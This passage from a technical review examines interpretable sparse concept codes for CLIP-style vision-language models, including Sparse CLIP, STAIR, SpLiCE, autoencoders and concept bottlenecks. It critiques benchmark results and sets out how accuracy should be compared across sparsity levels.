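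They also tried the two usual ways of making an autoencoder sparse, an L1 penalty on the total weight and top-k selection with $k = 512$. Both did much worse than the ReLU. These methods cut the number of active features sharply at the start of training, whereas with the ReLU it fell gradually. The researchers think the early sparsity left the model with too little capacity to learn.

That is plausible, but top-k also gives a learning signal only to the selected features, so a feature that starts out weak may never improve. A run in which $k$ starts high and falls slowly could distinguish between the two explanations. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an L1 penalty also lowered accuracy, from 88.0% to 87.2%, but it left only 0.03% of the features at zero, so it wasn't much of a test of sparsity.

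*Sparse CLIP* controls sparsity by limiting the logit scale (the inverse of CLIP's temperature), which ended at 100 in the original model. The paper reports that lower limits produce fewer active features, but that accuracy falls substantially at a limit of 20. It does not fully explain this.

A rough calculation suggests how the scale could affect sparsity. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, suppose the correct text leads all its rivals by the same margin. To have even odds against all of them together, it needs a lead of $\ln(32{,}767)$, or about 10.4, after scaling. This requires a lead in cosine similarity of 0.10 at a scale of 100, 0.26 at 40 and 0.52 at 20. Non-negative codes can't have a similarity below zero, so a large lead leaves little room for mismatched codes to overlap, and the model has to switch off more features. At a scale of 20, the required lead may be too large for many pairs.

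### Classification holds up better than retrieval

For the main experiment, the researchers trained ViT-L/14 models on about six passes through 2.2 billion image-text pairs. They capped the logit scale at 50 for the model they call Sparse and at 40 for Sparse+. The table compares both with a dense baseline. A retrieval counts as correct only if the top-ranked item is a match.

| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
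|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per image | 768 | about 390–470 | about 280–340 |
| **Average of six general classification tests** | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| ObjectNet | 75.9 | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled an earlier network) | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| **Average of six fine-grained tests** | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Aircraft | 50.8 | 53.7 | 48.5 |
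| Objects cropped from COCO images | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| COCO, image from caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| COCO, caption from image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Sparse training does not reduce average classification performance. This is good evidence that an interpretable model need not classify worse, because it comes from a large model with a strong baseline. However, the Sparse model does worse on some of the tests. Its entire gain on the general tests comes from ImageNet-A, and on the other five its average is about 0.2 points below the dense model's.

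Accuracy on ImageNet falls by 0.9 points. With 50,000 test images, the 95% interval for this drop is about 0.4 to 1.4 points, even if we treat the two accuracies as coming from separate samples. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of test images, but it could be larger than one point, so these figures don't establish non-inferiority at a one-point margin. It is also not much smaller than the 1.3 points lost with the Prisma autoencoder.

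On the aircraft test, the Sparse model scores 2.9 points higher than the dense one and Sparse+ scores 2.3 points lower, although the two sparse models differ only in their logit scale limit. The paper reports one training run of each model, so we can't tell how much of this is chance. The same is true of half-point differences in the averages.

The loss is clearer in retrieval. The Sparse model loses 1.8 points when finding an image from its caption and 2.8 when finding a caption from an image. Sparse+ loses 3.7 and 5.7 points. Both sparse models still beat OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which scores 36.5 and 56.4 on the same tasks. But that model learned from different data, so comparing against it would make the loss from sparse training look like a gain.

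The researchers suggest that few active features and a low logit scale make the model focus on the main subject of an image. COCO captions often mention several things, so a model that captures the dog but misses the frisbee will confuse similar pictures. The results for cropped objects fit this account, since both sparse models do better on crops, which have one main subject. A dense model trained with the same limit on the logit scale would show whether the limit itself is partly responsible, but the paper doesn't report one.

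The researchers also used the three image encoders in systems that answer questions about pictures. They connected each encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, through a small network called an adapter. They first trained the adapter alone, then trained it together with the language model.

| Benchmark | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 39.6 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
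| AI2D (diagrams) | 67.2 | 66.4 | 70.6 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 48.9 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 80.8 | 82.0 | 80.7 |

Neither sparse encoder does clearly worse than the dense one. The differences show no obvious pattern, and the largest drop is 0.8 points. As with a retrained classifier, though, the adapter and the language model can learn to use whatever the encoder provides. If the adapter takes the sparse codes directly as input, as the paper's description implies, its first layer also has 72 times as many inputs as with the dense encoder.

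### Is it the sparsity or the size?

Widening the projection adds about 42 million weights to the image encoder, or 14% of its size. The researchers leave open whether the gains come from sparsity or from the additional weights.

Their small experiments seem to answer this question, since widening the layer without a ReLU didn't help. But a wider linear layer hardly adds any capacity in the first place. If $h_V$ and $h_L$ are the outputs of the two encoders before projection, the dot product of the projected vectors is

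$$(W_V h_V) \cdot (W_L h_L) = h_V^\top \, (W_V^\top W_L) \, h_L$$

Only the product $W_V^\top W_L$ matters here, and a model of ordinary width can already represent practically any such product. With a ReLU in between, the same extra weights can compute functions that a linear layer cannot. A fair control would give the dense model an extra non-linear layer with as many weights and an output of 768 dense numbers. If that model beat the sparse model on ImageNet, sparsity would be reducing performance in a way that the present comparison does not show.

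There is also no autoencoder trained on the dense ViT-L/14 baseline. The Prisma autoencoder works on a smaller model and has about 900 active features, so its losses don't show what a post hoc method could achieve with 300 or 400. Zaigrajew and colleagues' autoencoder for another ViT-L/14 kept 98.4% of a probe's predictions with 256 active features. Native training may still be better with so few active features, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

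The result offers little help to anyone who already relies on a dense CLIP. The codes describe the new model, and the researchers say that what they learn from it doesn't transfer directly to existing dense models. A developer can switch to a natively sparse model, which requires new training and tests, but an auditor who has to explain the old model's predictions can't use the new one to do so.

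### What the active features contain

*Sparse CLIP* reports that 0.66% of features are active in its Sparse model and 0.47% in Sparse+, or about 365 and 260 of 55,296. Its direct counts are somewhat higher, averaging 469 on ImageNet and 386 on a sample of web images for Sparse, and 344 and 281 for Sparse+. These codes are shorter than the dense embedding, but about ten times as long as the lists of up to 30 concepts that Bhalla and colleagues recommend. The good classification results therefore don't apply to codes short enough for a person to read in full.

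On Dreyer and colleagues' clarity measure, which rates how similar the images behind each feature are, the sparse models do better than the autoencoders.

| | Clarity, ImageNet | Clarity, web images |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the dataset, for comparison | 0.485 | 0.422 |
| Prisma autoencoder | 0.519 | 0.509 |
| Sparse | 0.549 | 0.542 |
| Sparse+ | 0.559 | 0.557 |

Part of this advantage may come from narrower features. Excluding features that never respond, the average Sparse+ feature responds to about 0.7% of ImageNet images and the average Prisma autoencoder feature to about 4%, based on the published counts. Images in a smaller group tend to be more alike, just as photographs of corgis resemble one another more than photographs of dogs do. Comparing features of similar breadth would be more convincing.

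The stronger result is that the features work for both images and texts, unlike most of those in Papadimitriou and colleagues' autoencoders. *Sparse CLIP* repeats that group's analysis on Sparse+ and describes its features as dominated by multimodal ones, though it only plots the distribution and gives no percentage. This makes sense because the loss compares the codes directly, and a feature that is active only for images can't raise the similarity of any pair. The shared features also explain why direct comparison works so well here. Sparse+ reaches 77.0% on ImageNet this way, while the best post hoc codes that Lee and colleagues compared directly reached 26.6%, on a smaller CLIP.

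Shared features are also easier to name. The researchers ran 98,619 English words through the text encoder to find which ones activate each feature most strongly. One feature responds to the words "David Beckham" and to pictures of him. The researchers report that words and images correspond closely for most features, but again they don't quantify this.

Some names are misleading. One feature responds most strongly to words about conjunctivitis, but its images include eye make-up. Someone who saw "conjunctivitis" listed for a photograph of mascara would wrongly conclude that the model had detected an infection. Features can also change meaning during training. The Beckham feature first responded to goatees and then to the actor Ryan Gosling, so names assigned to one version of a model may not hold for the next.

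### An earlier attempt with a fixed vocabulary

Three years before *Sparse CLIP*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Apple tried to name every coordinate in advance. In *STAIR* (2023), they replaced CLIP's last layer with one that assigns a weight to each of the 30,522 words and word fragments in the vocabulary of the language model BERT. For each word or fragment, the layer takes the strongest response anywhere in the image, sets negative values to zero and applies a logarithm to reduce very large weights.

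They added a penalty to the contrastive loss:

$$\sum_k \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_k^{(i)} \right)^2$$

Here $a_k^{(i)}$ is the weight of word $k$ for item $i$ in a batch of $N$. Squaring the average penalizes using the same word for every item, so the model spreads its weight over many words and uses each one rarely.

The penalty doesn't force the model to use a word in its ordinary sense. When Chen and colleagues trained the model in a single stage, the strongest words for pictures of teddy bears were "eminent" and "nottingham", and "clue" came to stand for skiing. They solved this by training in three stages. In the first, a caption may activate only the words it contains, which ties the image code to real words. In the second, the text encoder learns to match the fixed image encoder. In the third, both encoders train together without restrictions.

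| Model | Batch size | ImageNet | COCO, image from caption | COCO, caption from image | Class name is the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense CLIP | 16,384 | 65.1 | 36.2 | 53.4 | 13.7 |
| STAIR, single stage | 16,384 | 64.0 | 40.5 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| STAIR, three stages | 16,384 | 65.6 | 41.1 | 57.7 | 32.9 |
| Dense CLIP, larger batch | 32,768 | 68.3 | 39.0 | 57.4 | – |

The last column shows how often the class name, or a piece of it, ranked first in the vocabulary on ImageNet images. The two versions of STAIR are almost equally accurate, but the single-stage version is gibberish while the other is fairly readable. This is the clearest demonstration that a code can be sparse and accurate without being readable. The words attached to the single-stage features are useless, though a reader could perhaps rename the features afterwards, as *Sparse CLIP* does with its own.

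STAIR's retrieval gains over the first dense model are large, at 4.9 and 4.3 points. The three-stage model trained for twice as many steps as that baseline, but the extra training can't explain most of the gain, since the single-stage model did nearly as well with the same training as the baseline. The choice of baseline matters more, because dense CLIP with a batch twice as large closes most of the gap on COCO and overtakes STAIR by 2.7 points on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues didn't report STAIR with the larger batch, so we don't know whether it would have kept its lead.

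The three-stage model beat the baseline on seven of the nine classification datasets tested and scored about 1.5 points lower on each of the other two, which contain satellite or aerial images. Its largest gain was on photographs of house numbers, from 42.0% to 53.0%. With linear probes, it beat the baseline on all nine, but its probes had 30,522 inputs, compared with 512 for the baseline.

Sparse training improved retrieval in STAIR but harmed it in *Sparse CLIP*. This may be because STAIR scores each word separately in every part of the image, so a small frisbee can activate its own word even if a dog fills most of the picture. Within STAIR, stronger sparsity still lowered performance, more for retrieval than for classification, so the two papers agree on the direction of the effect.

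STAIR's image codes aren't short either. Chen and colleagues report that they have about as many active words as the dense embedding has coordinates (512), while text codes have far fewer. Even the strongest words don't all describe the image. For a seagull on a beach, the top twenty include "plumage", "waves" and "beach", but also "reintroduced", "schleswig" and "republished". Many images activate "https" because the web captions in the training data often contained links.

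### Borrowing a language model's features

Training an image encoder from scratch takes a lot of compute, and naming its features takes further work. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid both by training only the projector, a linear layer that connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model. The projector turns each image patch into a vector the language model can process, called a visual token. The features in public autoencoders for the language model already have written descriptions, such as "terms and concepts related to birds".

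Normally these features don't describe visual tokens well, because the autoencoder learned only from text. Kravets and colleagues therefore add its reconstruction error on the visual tokens to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{l \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert^2$$

Here $e^l$ is a visual token at layer $l$ of the language model, and $M$ is the set of constrained layers, which in most tests is the first five. The projector has to produce tokens that lead to good answers and can be reconstructed from text features.

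To measure readability, they took the three strongest features at each layer and asked another language model whether at least one described something visible in the image. With DINOv2 as the image encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the constraint roughly tripled how often at least one did. The constraint's effect on performance varies a good deal. Each cell gives the score without the constraint, then the score with it.

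| Language model | Image encoder | GQA | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 43.0 / 41.0 | 80.2 / 75.1 | 38.6 / 34.5 |
| | DINOv2 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 72.5 / 74.9 | 39.2 / 41.1 |
| | I-JEPA | 40.5 / 39.2 | 76.4 / 69.1 | 35.6 / 30.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.6 / 44.2 | 82.5 / 77.0 | 43.9 / 42.7 |
| | DINOv2 | 47.4 / 47.3 | 83.0 / 82.0 | 41.0 / 44.2 |
| | I-JEPA | 44.9 / 42.4 | 78.5 / 79.0 | 37.7 / 34.2 |
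| Llama-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3 / 44.5 | 76.5 / 79.6 | 40.9 / 44.1 |
| | DINOv2 | 41.0 / 51.6 | 78.5 / 83.3 | 36.6 / 42.6 |
| | I-JEPA | 39.6 / 44.5 | 77.6 / 78.0 | 32.3 / 41.0 |

GQA consists of questions about objects and their relations, and LLaVA-Bench is scored on free-form answers. The fourth benchmark, MME, has a maximum score of 2,800 points. Total MME scores fell for five of the six Gemma combinations, by as much as 208 points, and rose for all three Llama combinations, by 101 to 176 points.

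With CLIP and either Gemma model, the constraint lowers every score in the table, by up to 5.6 points. With Llama, it raises every score. Kravets and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser there, steering training away from poor solutions. But the unconstrained Llama systems look unusually weak. On GQA, each scores below the corresponding system with Gemma-2-2B, a language model about a quarter of the size. The constraint may have repaired a projector that had trained badly, in which case better training without the constraint could produce a similar gain.

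As in a hybrid, the language model still receives dense visual tokens, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The scores therefore measure how much performance is lost by making the tokens easier to interpret, but they don't show how well the system would answer from the sparse code alone.

It also works least well with CLIP. When a feature named an object in the picture, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that activated it most lay inside the object's bounding box. With Gemma-2-2B, it did 93% of the time for DINOv2 but only 20% for CLIP. With CLIP, the "cat" feature often activates on a patch of background, so it shows that the picture contains a cat but not where the cat is.

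## How should performance be compared across sparsity levels?

The accuracies in the previous sections come from codes with 3 to well over 1,000 active concepts. Accuracy varies with sparsity, so comparing two methods at different sparsity levels doesn't show which is better. A fair comparison tests both methods at many sparsity levels, with the same model, images and class texts, and plots the drop in accuracy against the number of active concepts per image.

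To draw this curve, researchers vary the penalty $\lambda$ in SpLiCE and $k$ in a top-k autoencoder. If they train a classifier on the codes, they should retrain it at every sparsity level, as Panousis and Marcos do for each threshold at which they count a concept as active. Otherwise, a classifier trained on 200 concepts would do badly with 20 simply because it had learned to rely on the other 180.

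A plot of performance against sparsity has to show sparsity as the number of concepts used per image, because one per cent is 150 of SpLiCE's 15,000 words but about 490 of the Prisma autoencoder's 49,152 features. An average count can still mislead, since an average of 20 could mean 20 concepts for every image, or 5 for half of them and 35 for the rest. If the crowded scenes get 35, the method keeps its accuracy on these difficult images by using more concepts than the average suggests. Reporting the 95th percentile beside the average would reveal this uneven use.

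### How many concepts can people use?

The limit of about 32 concepts comes from a user study by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively, and the fourth saw example images instead.

Each participant worked through ten photographs. Those in the concept groups marked which concepts were present, and a program used their answers to score four possible scene classes. They then guessed which class the model had predicted.

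| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Model's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the highest-scoring class matched the model's prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concepts lead to the model's prediction, so people who recognized every concept correctly would have scored 100%. Even with 8 concepts, people's mistakes led to the wrong class about a third of the time.

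These results show no sharp change at 32 concepts. Recognition falls more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and the last column hardly changes. The limit of 32 comes mainly from another part of the study, in which participants saw how often explanations of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's predictions and chose the size they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. They had no option between 32 and 64, so their choices don't show whether the limit is 32 or, for example, 45.

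The task also differs from reading a SpLiCE code. Participants had to check every concept, including absent ones. SpLiCE lists only the active ones, so people might cope with longer lists. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations than their participants, who had little experience with machine learning. So 32 is a reasonable convention, not a measured limit of human understanding. A test could mainly use 8, 16 and 32 active concepts, since people have tried these sizes.

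Readers often see fewer concepts than the code contains. For their example images, Bhalla and colleagues show only the top seven words from codes of 7 to 20 words. The accuracy that corresponds to this display is the accuracy obtained with those seven words alone.

In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) tested concept bottleneck models for CUB's 200 bird species by keeping the five largest weights for each class in the final classifier and setting the rest to zero. This changed 49% of predictions for a label-free bottleneck, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV. All three take their concepts from a language model. A list of the five strongest concepts can therefore be a poor explanation of a prediction that used many more.

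### Why the dense end of the curve proves nothing

Bhalla and colleagues also ran SpLiCE with 512 active concepts, as many as the embedding has coordinates.

| Dataset | Dense CLIP | SpLiCE, 512 active concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| MIT States | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| ImageNet | 0.552 | 0.552 |

SpLiCE completely recovers CLIP's zero-shot accuracy at this sparsity level, but so would almost any large dictionary.

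Carathéodory's theorem applies here as it did to the autoencoders: 512 atoms are enough to rebuild any positive combination in 512 dimensions. It remains to show that a given embedding is a positive combination of the words at all. SpLiCE's centring step practically ensures this. If $c_k$ is the embedding of word $k$ and $\bar c$ the average over all the words, then

$$\sum_k (c_k - \bar c) = 0$$

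The centred word vectors sum to zero, so each is the negative of the sum of the others. A negative weight on one word can therefore be replaced by positive weights on the others. Rescaling the vectors to length one changes the weights but not this conclusion. Unless the 15,000 word vectors lie in a smaller subspace, which is very unlikely, their positive combinations include every vector in the space. SpLiCE could then rebuild the embedding of any image, including one of pure static, with 512 words.

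A large random dictionary has the same property. Positive combinations of random directions cover the whole space unless all the directions lie on one side of a plane through the origin. By Wendel's theorem, the chance that they do in 512 dimensions is one half for 1,024 directions and practically zero for 15,000. A dictionary of 15,000 random directions with arbitrary names could therefore also match CLIP at 512 concepts.

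The dense end is still useful for finding mistakes. If accuracy doesn't approach the dense value there, something is probably wrong with the solver or the evaluation.

The 1.8-point gain on CIFAR-100 also needs an explanation, because an exact reconstruction would leave every prediction unchanged. One possible cause is that SpLiCE's centring and rescaling lose part of the image average, as calculated earlier. Researchers could separate this effect from that of sparse coding by applying the same centring and rescaling to the dense embeddings and using the result as a second baseline.

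### Why easy tasks prove little

Even a very short code has room for much more than a class label. The number of bits that a choice of concepts can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices:

$$\log_2 \binom{15{,}000}{3} \approx 39 \qquad\qquad \log_2 \binom{15{,}000}{20} \approx 216$$

Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, and identifying one of ten takes 3.3. A single word from a 15,000-word vocabulary can carry nearly 14 bits, and the weights add more.

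These figures are upper limits, since most combinations of words never occur. They make good accuracy with a few concepts less surprising, but they don't prove that a code will classify well. A code could contain the class label and almost nothing else, and a test that checks only the label wouldn't reveal what was missing. The limits are also the same whether or not the concepts are named correctly.

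Competing dictionaries should also be the same size. By the same calculation, a choice of 20 concepts from 500 can carry about 118 bits, little more than half of what a choice of 20 from 15,000 can. Bhalla and colleagues kept the dictionaries the same size when they compared words with random and learned dictionaries.

Harder tests require more information about each image. CUB's annotators marked about a tenth of its 312 attributes as present in a typical photograph. Recording which attributes are present takes at most about 146 bits, and fewer if attributes tend to occur together. A code with enough information to identify the species may still not have enough to determine which of these attributes the photograph shows.

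A test set should therefore include at least four kinds of task:

- **Image-text retrieval.** Finding one image among 1,024 takes only 10 bits, the same as an ImageNet label, but one caption may mention a frisbee and the next one snow. Retrieval therefore tests many parts of the code. Comparisons need the same pool of candidates, because larger pools contain more near-matches.
- **Fine-grained classification.** Classes such as species of flower differ in details that a small or general dictionary may lack.
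- **Images with several objects.** A code can keep the dog and drop the frisbee without affecting a test that only asks for the main object. SpLiCE's nine-point loss on VOC2007 suggests that this matters.
- **Shifted data.** A dictionary learned from one collection of images may work less well on another.

Shifted data can harm explanations as well as accuracy. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same network to learn directions for 32 concepts from two collections of labelled images. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, even though most directions detected their concepts well within their own collection. The two directions for "bag", for example, were nearly unrelated.

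Average accuracy can hide failures on data that differs from the training set. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training images show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. A probe on SpLiCE's codes classified 98% of landbirds on land correctly but only 48% of waterbirds on land. Removing words such as "bamboo" and "forest" from the codes raised accuracy to 60% for waterbirds on land and lowered it to 97% for landbirds on land. Bhalla and colleagues don't give the corresponding figures for a probe on dense embeddings, so these results don't show how much accuracy was lost by using sparse codes.

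Srivastava and colleagues include a dense baseline in their Waterbirds test. Their bottleneck scored 0.9 points below the baseline on the original CUB photographs, but both reached 69.83% accuracy when the same birds appeared on new backgrounds. This is encouraging, although the two models may have made different mistakes.

### Testing the code and testing the reconstruction

Most accuracy figures for SpLiCE and autoencoders come from the dense reconstruction. In zero-shot classification, the reconstruction adds no information to the sparse code, because each class score is a sum of one term per active concept, as in the earlier formula for SpLiCE, plus a term that is the same for every image. A program can compute the score from the code and a fixed table of similarities between atoms and class texts.

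The sum gives the score of a reconstruction that hasn't been rescaled to length one. Rescaling divides all class scores for an image by the same number, so the winning class stays the same. But rescaling can change which image best matches a caption, because each image's score is divided by a different number. Retrieval tests should therefore rescale reconstructions exactly as they rescale dense embeddings.

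Probes need more care, because the result depends on which vectors they learn from.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | What good accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| No images; it uses class texts | Reconstructions | The code can replace the embedding in zero-shot classification |
| Dense embeddings | Reconstructions | The code can replace the embedding in an existing classifier |
| Reconstructions | Reconstructions | A retrained classifier can still find the information |
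| Codes | Codes | A classifier can work from the concept weights directly |

The two-dimensional example shows how these can differ. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the lasso lowered the weight of "grass" from 0.60 to 0.35. Suppose a probe trained on dense embeddings answers "lawn" whenever this weight is above 0.5. It would now get the image wrong, but a probe trained on the shrunken weights could learn a lower threshold, because the information is still there.

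Rao and colleagues, who proposed the feature-naming method described earlier, pass each image through CLIP and then through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. They train a linear probe to predict the class from the resulting codes, without using the reconstruction. A penalty on the probe's weights reduces the number of concepts used for each class.

A linear probe trained on the sparse code has an advantage over one trained on dense embeddings. Any linear probe with weights $V$ on the reconstruction is equivalent, apart from a constant, to a probe with weights $VD$ on the code. The reverse is not true, because a probe on the code can set the weight of every atom separately. For SpLiCE, that means 15,000 weights per class instead of 512. The probe can therefore fit more complicated patterns, but it can also overfit when there are few labelled images.

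If a probe on sparse codes beats one on dense embeddings, the reason may be that it has more inputs. A suitable control would be to pass the dense embedding through a random layer with a ReLU and as many outputs as the sparse code has dimensions, then train a probe on those outputs. If this control did equally well, the gain could not be attributed to the learned features.

### The number of effective concepts

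Concept bottleneck models can be sparse in a different place from SpLiCE. SpLiCE gives each image only a few active words, but in zero-shot classification every word has some similarity to every class. Srivastava and colleagues instead allow all the concept scores to be non-zero and make the final classifier sparse. They measure this by the number of effective concepts (NEC):

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \ne 0\}$$

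Here $C$ is the number of classes, $k$ the number of concepts in the bottleneck and $W_{ij}$ the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. If three classes use 3, 5 and 7 concepts, the NEC is 5. To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues start with a strong penalty on the weights and relax it gradually. They pick the closest result and remove the smallest weights until the NEC matches the chosen value. They recommend reporting accuracy at an NEC of 5, so that a person can inspect all the concepts behind a class score. They also recommend reporting the average of the accuracies at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

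The NEC is the average number of non-zero weights per class, not the number of concepts active in an image. With 1,000 classes, an NEC of 5 allows 5,000 non-zero weights, which may involve thousands of different concepts, and the model has to score all of them to find the winning class. SpLiCE with five active words chooses among the same 1,000 classes using only those five. Results at an NEC of 5 are therefore not comparable with SpLiCE results at five words.

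*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the NEC also becomes too strict when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the whole model to 15 concepts. A class may need more than five concepts, even if each photograph needs only a few, because its members can look as different as peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field.

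They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead. For each image and class, they multiply every concept's score by its weight, rank the products by absolute size and count how many are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the first four add up to 9.6 out of 10, so the count is four. The NCC is the average of these counts over all images and classes.

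This is closer to what a person would read, but the omitted 5% can decide a close case, and an average over 1,000 classes consists mostly of classes that nobody would consider for the image. De Santis and colleagues mention that one can also compute the NCC for the predicted class alone, which seems better suited to explaining a prediction.

One paper's ImageNet results show why methods should be compared at more than one sparsity level. At an NCC of 5, a label-free bottleneck reached 62.2% accuracy and the method of Rao and colleagues reached 60.2%. Averaged over six levels from 5 to 30, the method of Rao and colleagues was ahead, with 70.0% to the label-free bottleneck's 69.1%. The dense baseline also needs to use the same encoder as the sparse model. The method of Rao and colleagues used a CLIP encoder, but the paper's dense accuracy of 76.2% comes from an ordinary ResNet-50, so the difference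 between the two doesn't measure the accuracy lost to sparsity.

### What random concepts can do

Srivastava and colleagues prove that a bottleneck needs no meaningful concepts to be accurate if it has enough of them. Suppose a linear classifier with weights $w$ works on embeddings with $d$ coordinates. Replace the embedding with its dot products with $k$ random directions, and train a new linear classifier on these. The expected squared error in reproducing the original score is at most

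$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d$$

and zero for $k \ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embeddings along their most variable direction.

The proof splits $w$ into a part the random directions can reproduce and a part they can't. On average, $k$ random directions in $d$ dimensions capture a share $k/d$ of the squared length of any fixed vector. Once there are as many directions as dimensions, they capture all of it. The theorem is about the score, and accuracy can recover with fewer directions because small errors in the score often leave the winning class unchanged.

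This result assumes that the classifier can use all $k$ concepts for every class. Srivastava and colleagues tested what happens when it can't by comparing their own method, VLG-CBM, with a label-free bottleneck and an untrained bottleneck with 512 to 4,096 random directions. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to find which concepts appear in the training images, then trains the bottleneck to predict them.

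| Dataset and network | Random, NEC 5 | Random, average for NEC 5–30 | Label-free, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, average for NEC 5–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 77.5 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5 | 47.2 | 56.5 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 39.6 | 52.9 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
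| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 73.4 | 53.5 | 75.8 | 75.8 |

With CLIP, random concepts do much worse than real ones at an NEC of 5, which supports Srivastava and colleagues' argument that a small NEC limits leakage. But the advantage of real concepts shrinks quickly as the limit rises. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, VLG-CBM leads the random bottleneck by 32 points at an NEC of 5. Judging from the published averages, its average lead at NECs from 10 to 30 is only about 8 points.

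The last row is an exception, because random concepts reach 68.9% on CUB with five per class, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network, and beat the label-free bottleneck by 15 points. This network had already learned to separate the 200 species, so even a few random combinations of its outputs probably reveal the species. A small NEC therefore doesn't rule out leakage when the underlying network was trained on the same classes.

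### Random directions and random words

Another reason for caution in the same row is that VLG-CBM's accuracy is 75.8% both at an NEC of 5 and on average up to an NEC of 30. De Santis and colleagues found a less welcome explanation for this flat curve than the apparent one, that a model can use only five concepts per class without losing accuracy.

VLG-CBM first assigns concepts to classes, then searches for each concept only in images of its assigned classes. If "red bill" is assigned to only one species, the bottleneck learns to predict it only for images of that species, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words but kept this procedure, the model still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy with an NCC of only 1.5.

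They then looked for every concept in every image. VLG-CBM's accuracy fell to 69.1% at an NCC of 5 and averaged 72.3% across levels from 5 to 30. Random words did worse than before, and the usual tradeoff between accuracy and the number of concepts reappeared.

Random directions had not revealed this problem because they replaced the whole trained bottleneck, including the faulty annotation. Random words keep the procedure and change only the meaning of the concepts. A study that trains its bottleneck on automatically labelled concepts should include both controls. For a post hoc dictionary like SpLiCE's, an equal number of random directions is the more useful control, as in the comparison by Bhalla and colleagues. For autoencoders, the partly random versions by Korznikov and colleagues can serve the same purpose.

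De Santis and colleagues also applied the random-word test to their own method. The method takes concepts from a sparse autoencoder, has a language model name them and label sample images, and then trains a new bottleneck on those labels. On CUB, the real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words with 3 to 5 contributing concepts, but similar accuracy with 10 or more. Good accuracy at 20 or 30 concepts can therefore be weak evidence that the concepts matter, even though people could read that many. Plotting the random-word control beside the main curve would show how many concepts it takes for random words to perform about as well.

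### Class names and held-out data

Comparisons should control separately for class names, because if the dictionary contains them, an explanation can be just the name of the class CLIP predicted. De Santis and colleagues told their language model not to use class names as concepts, and made it try again if it did. With this restriction, their method reached 72.2% on ImageNet at an NCC of 5, four points below the dense network.

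Removing exact class names may not be enough. A dictionary without "red-breasted merganser" might still contain "merganser", which would identify the bird almost as well. But removing "bird" from a general vocabulary because it is an STL10 class would lose a word that any reader would expect. The best solution is to publish two curves, one with the class names and their close synonyms and one without. The difference between them shows how much of the accuracy depends on naming the answer.

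Researchers should also choose the penalty, the vocabulary and the number of concepts without looking at the test images. Suppose six sparsity levels all have a true accuracy of 75%, and each is tested on a separate set of 1,000 images. Each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the highest of the six would be about 1.7 points too high on average. Testing all six on the same images makes their errors more alike, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Srivastava and colleagues avoid the problem by tuning their settings on a tenth of the training data, or a twentieth for the largest scene dataset.

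The same rule applies to everything the method learns, including an autoencoder's features and SpLiCE's image average. Recomputing that average on each test set might improve the results, but it would give the sparse version information the dense baseline doesn't have.

### What to report

| Item | What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
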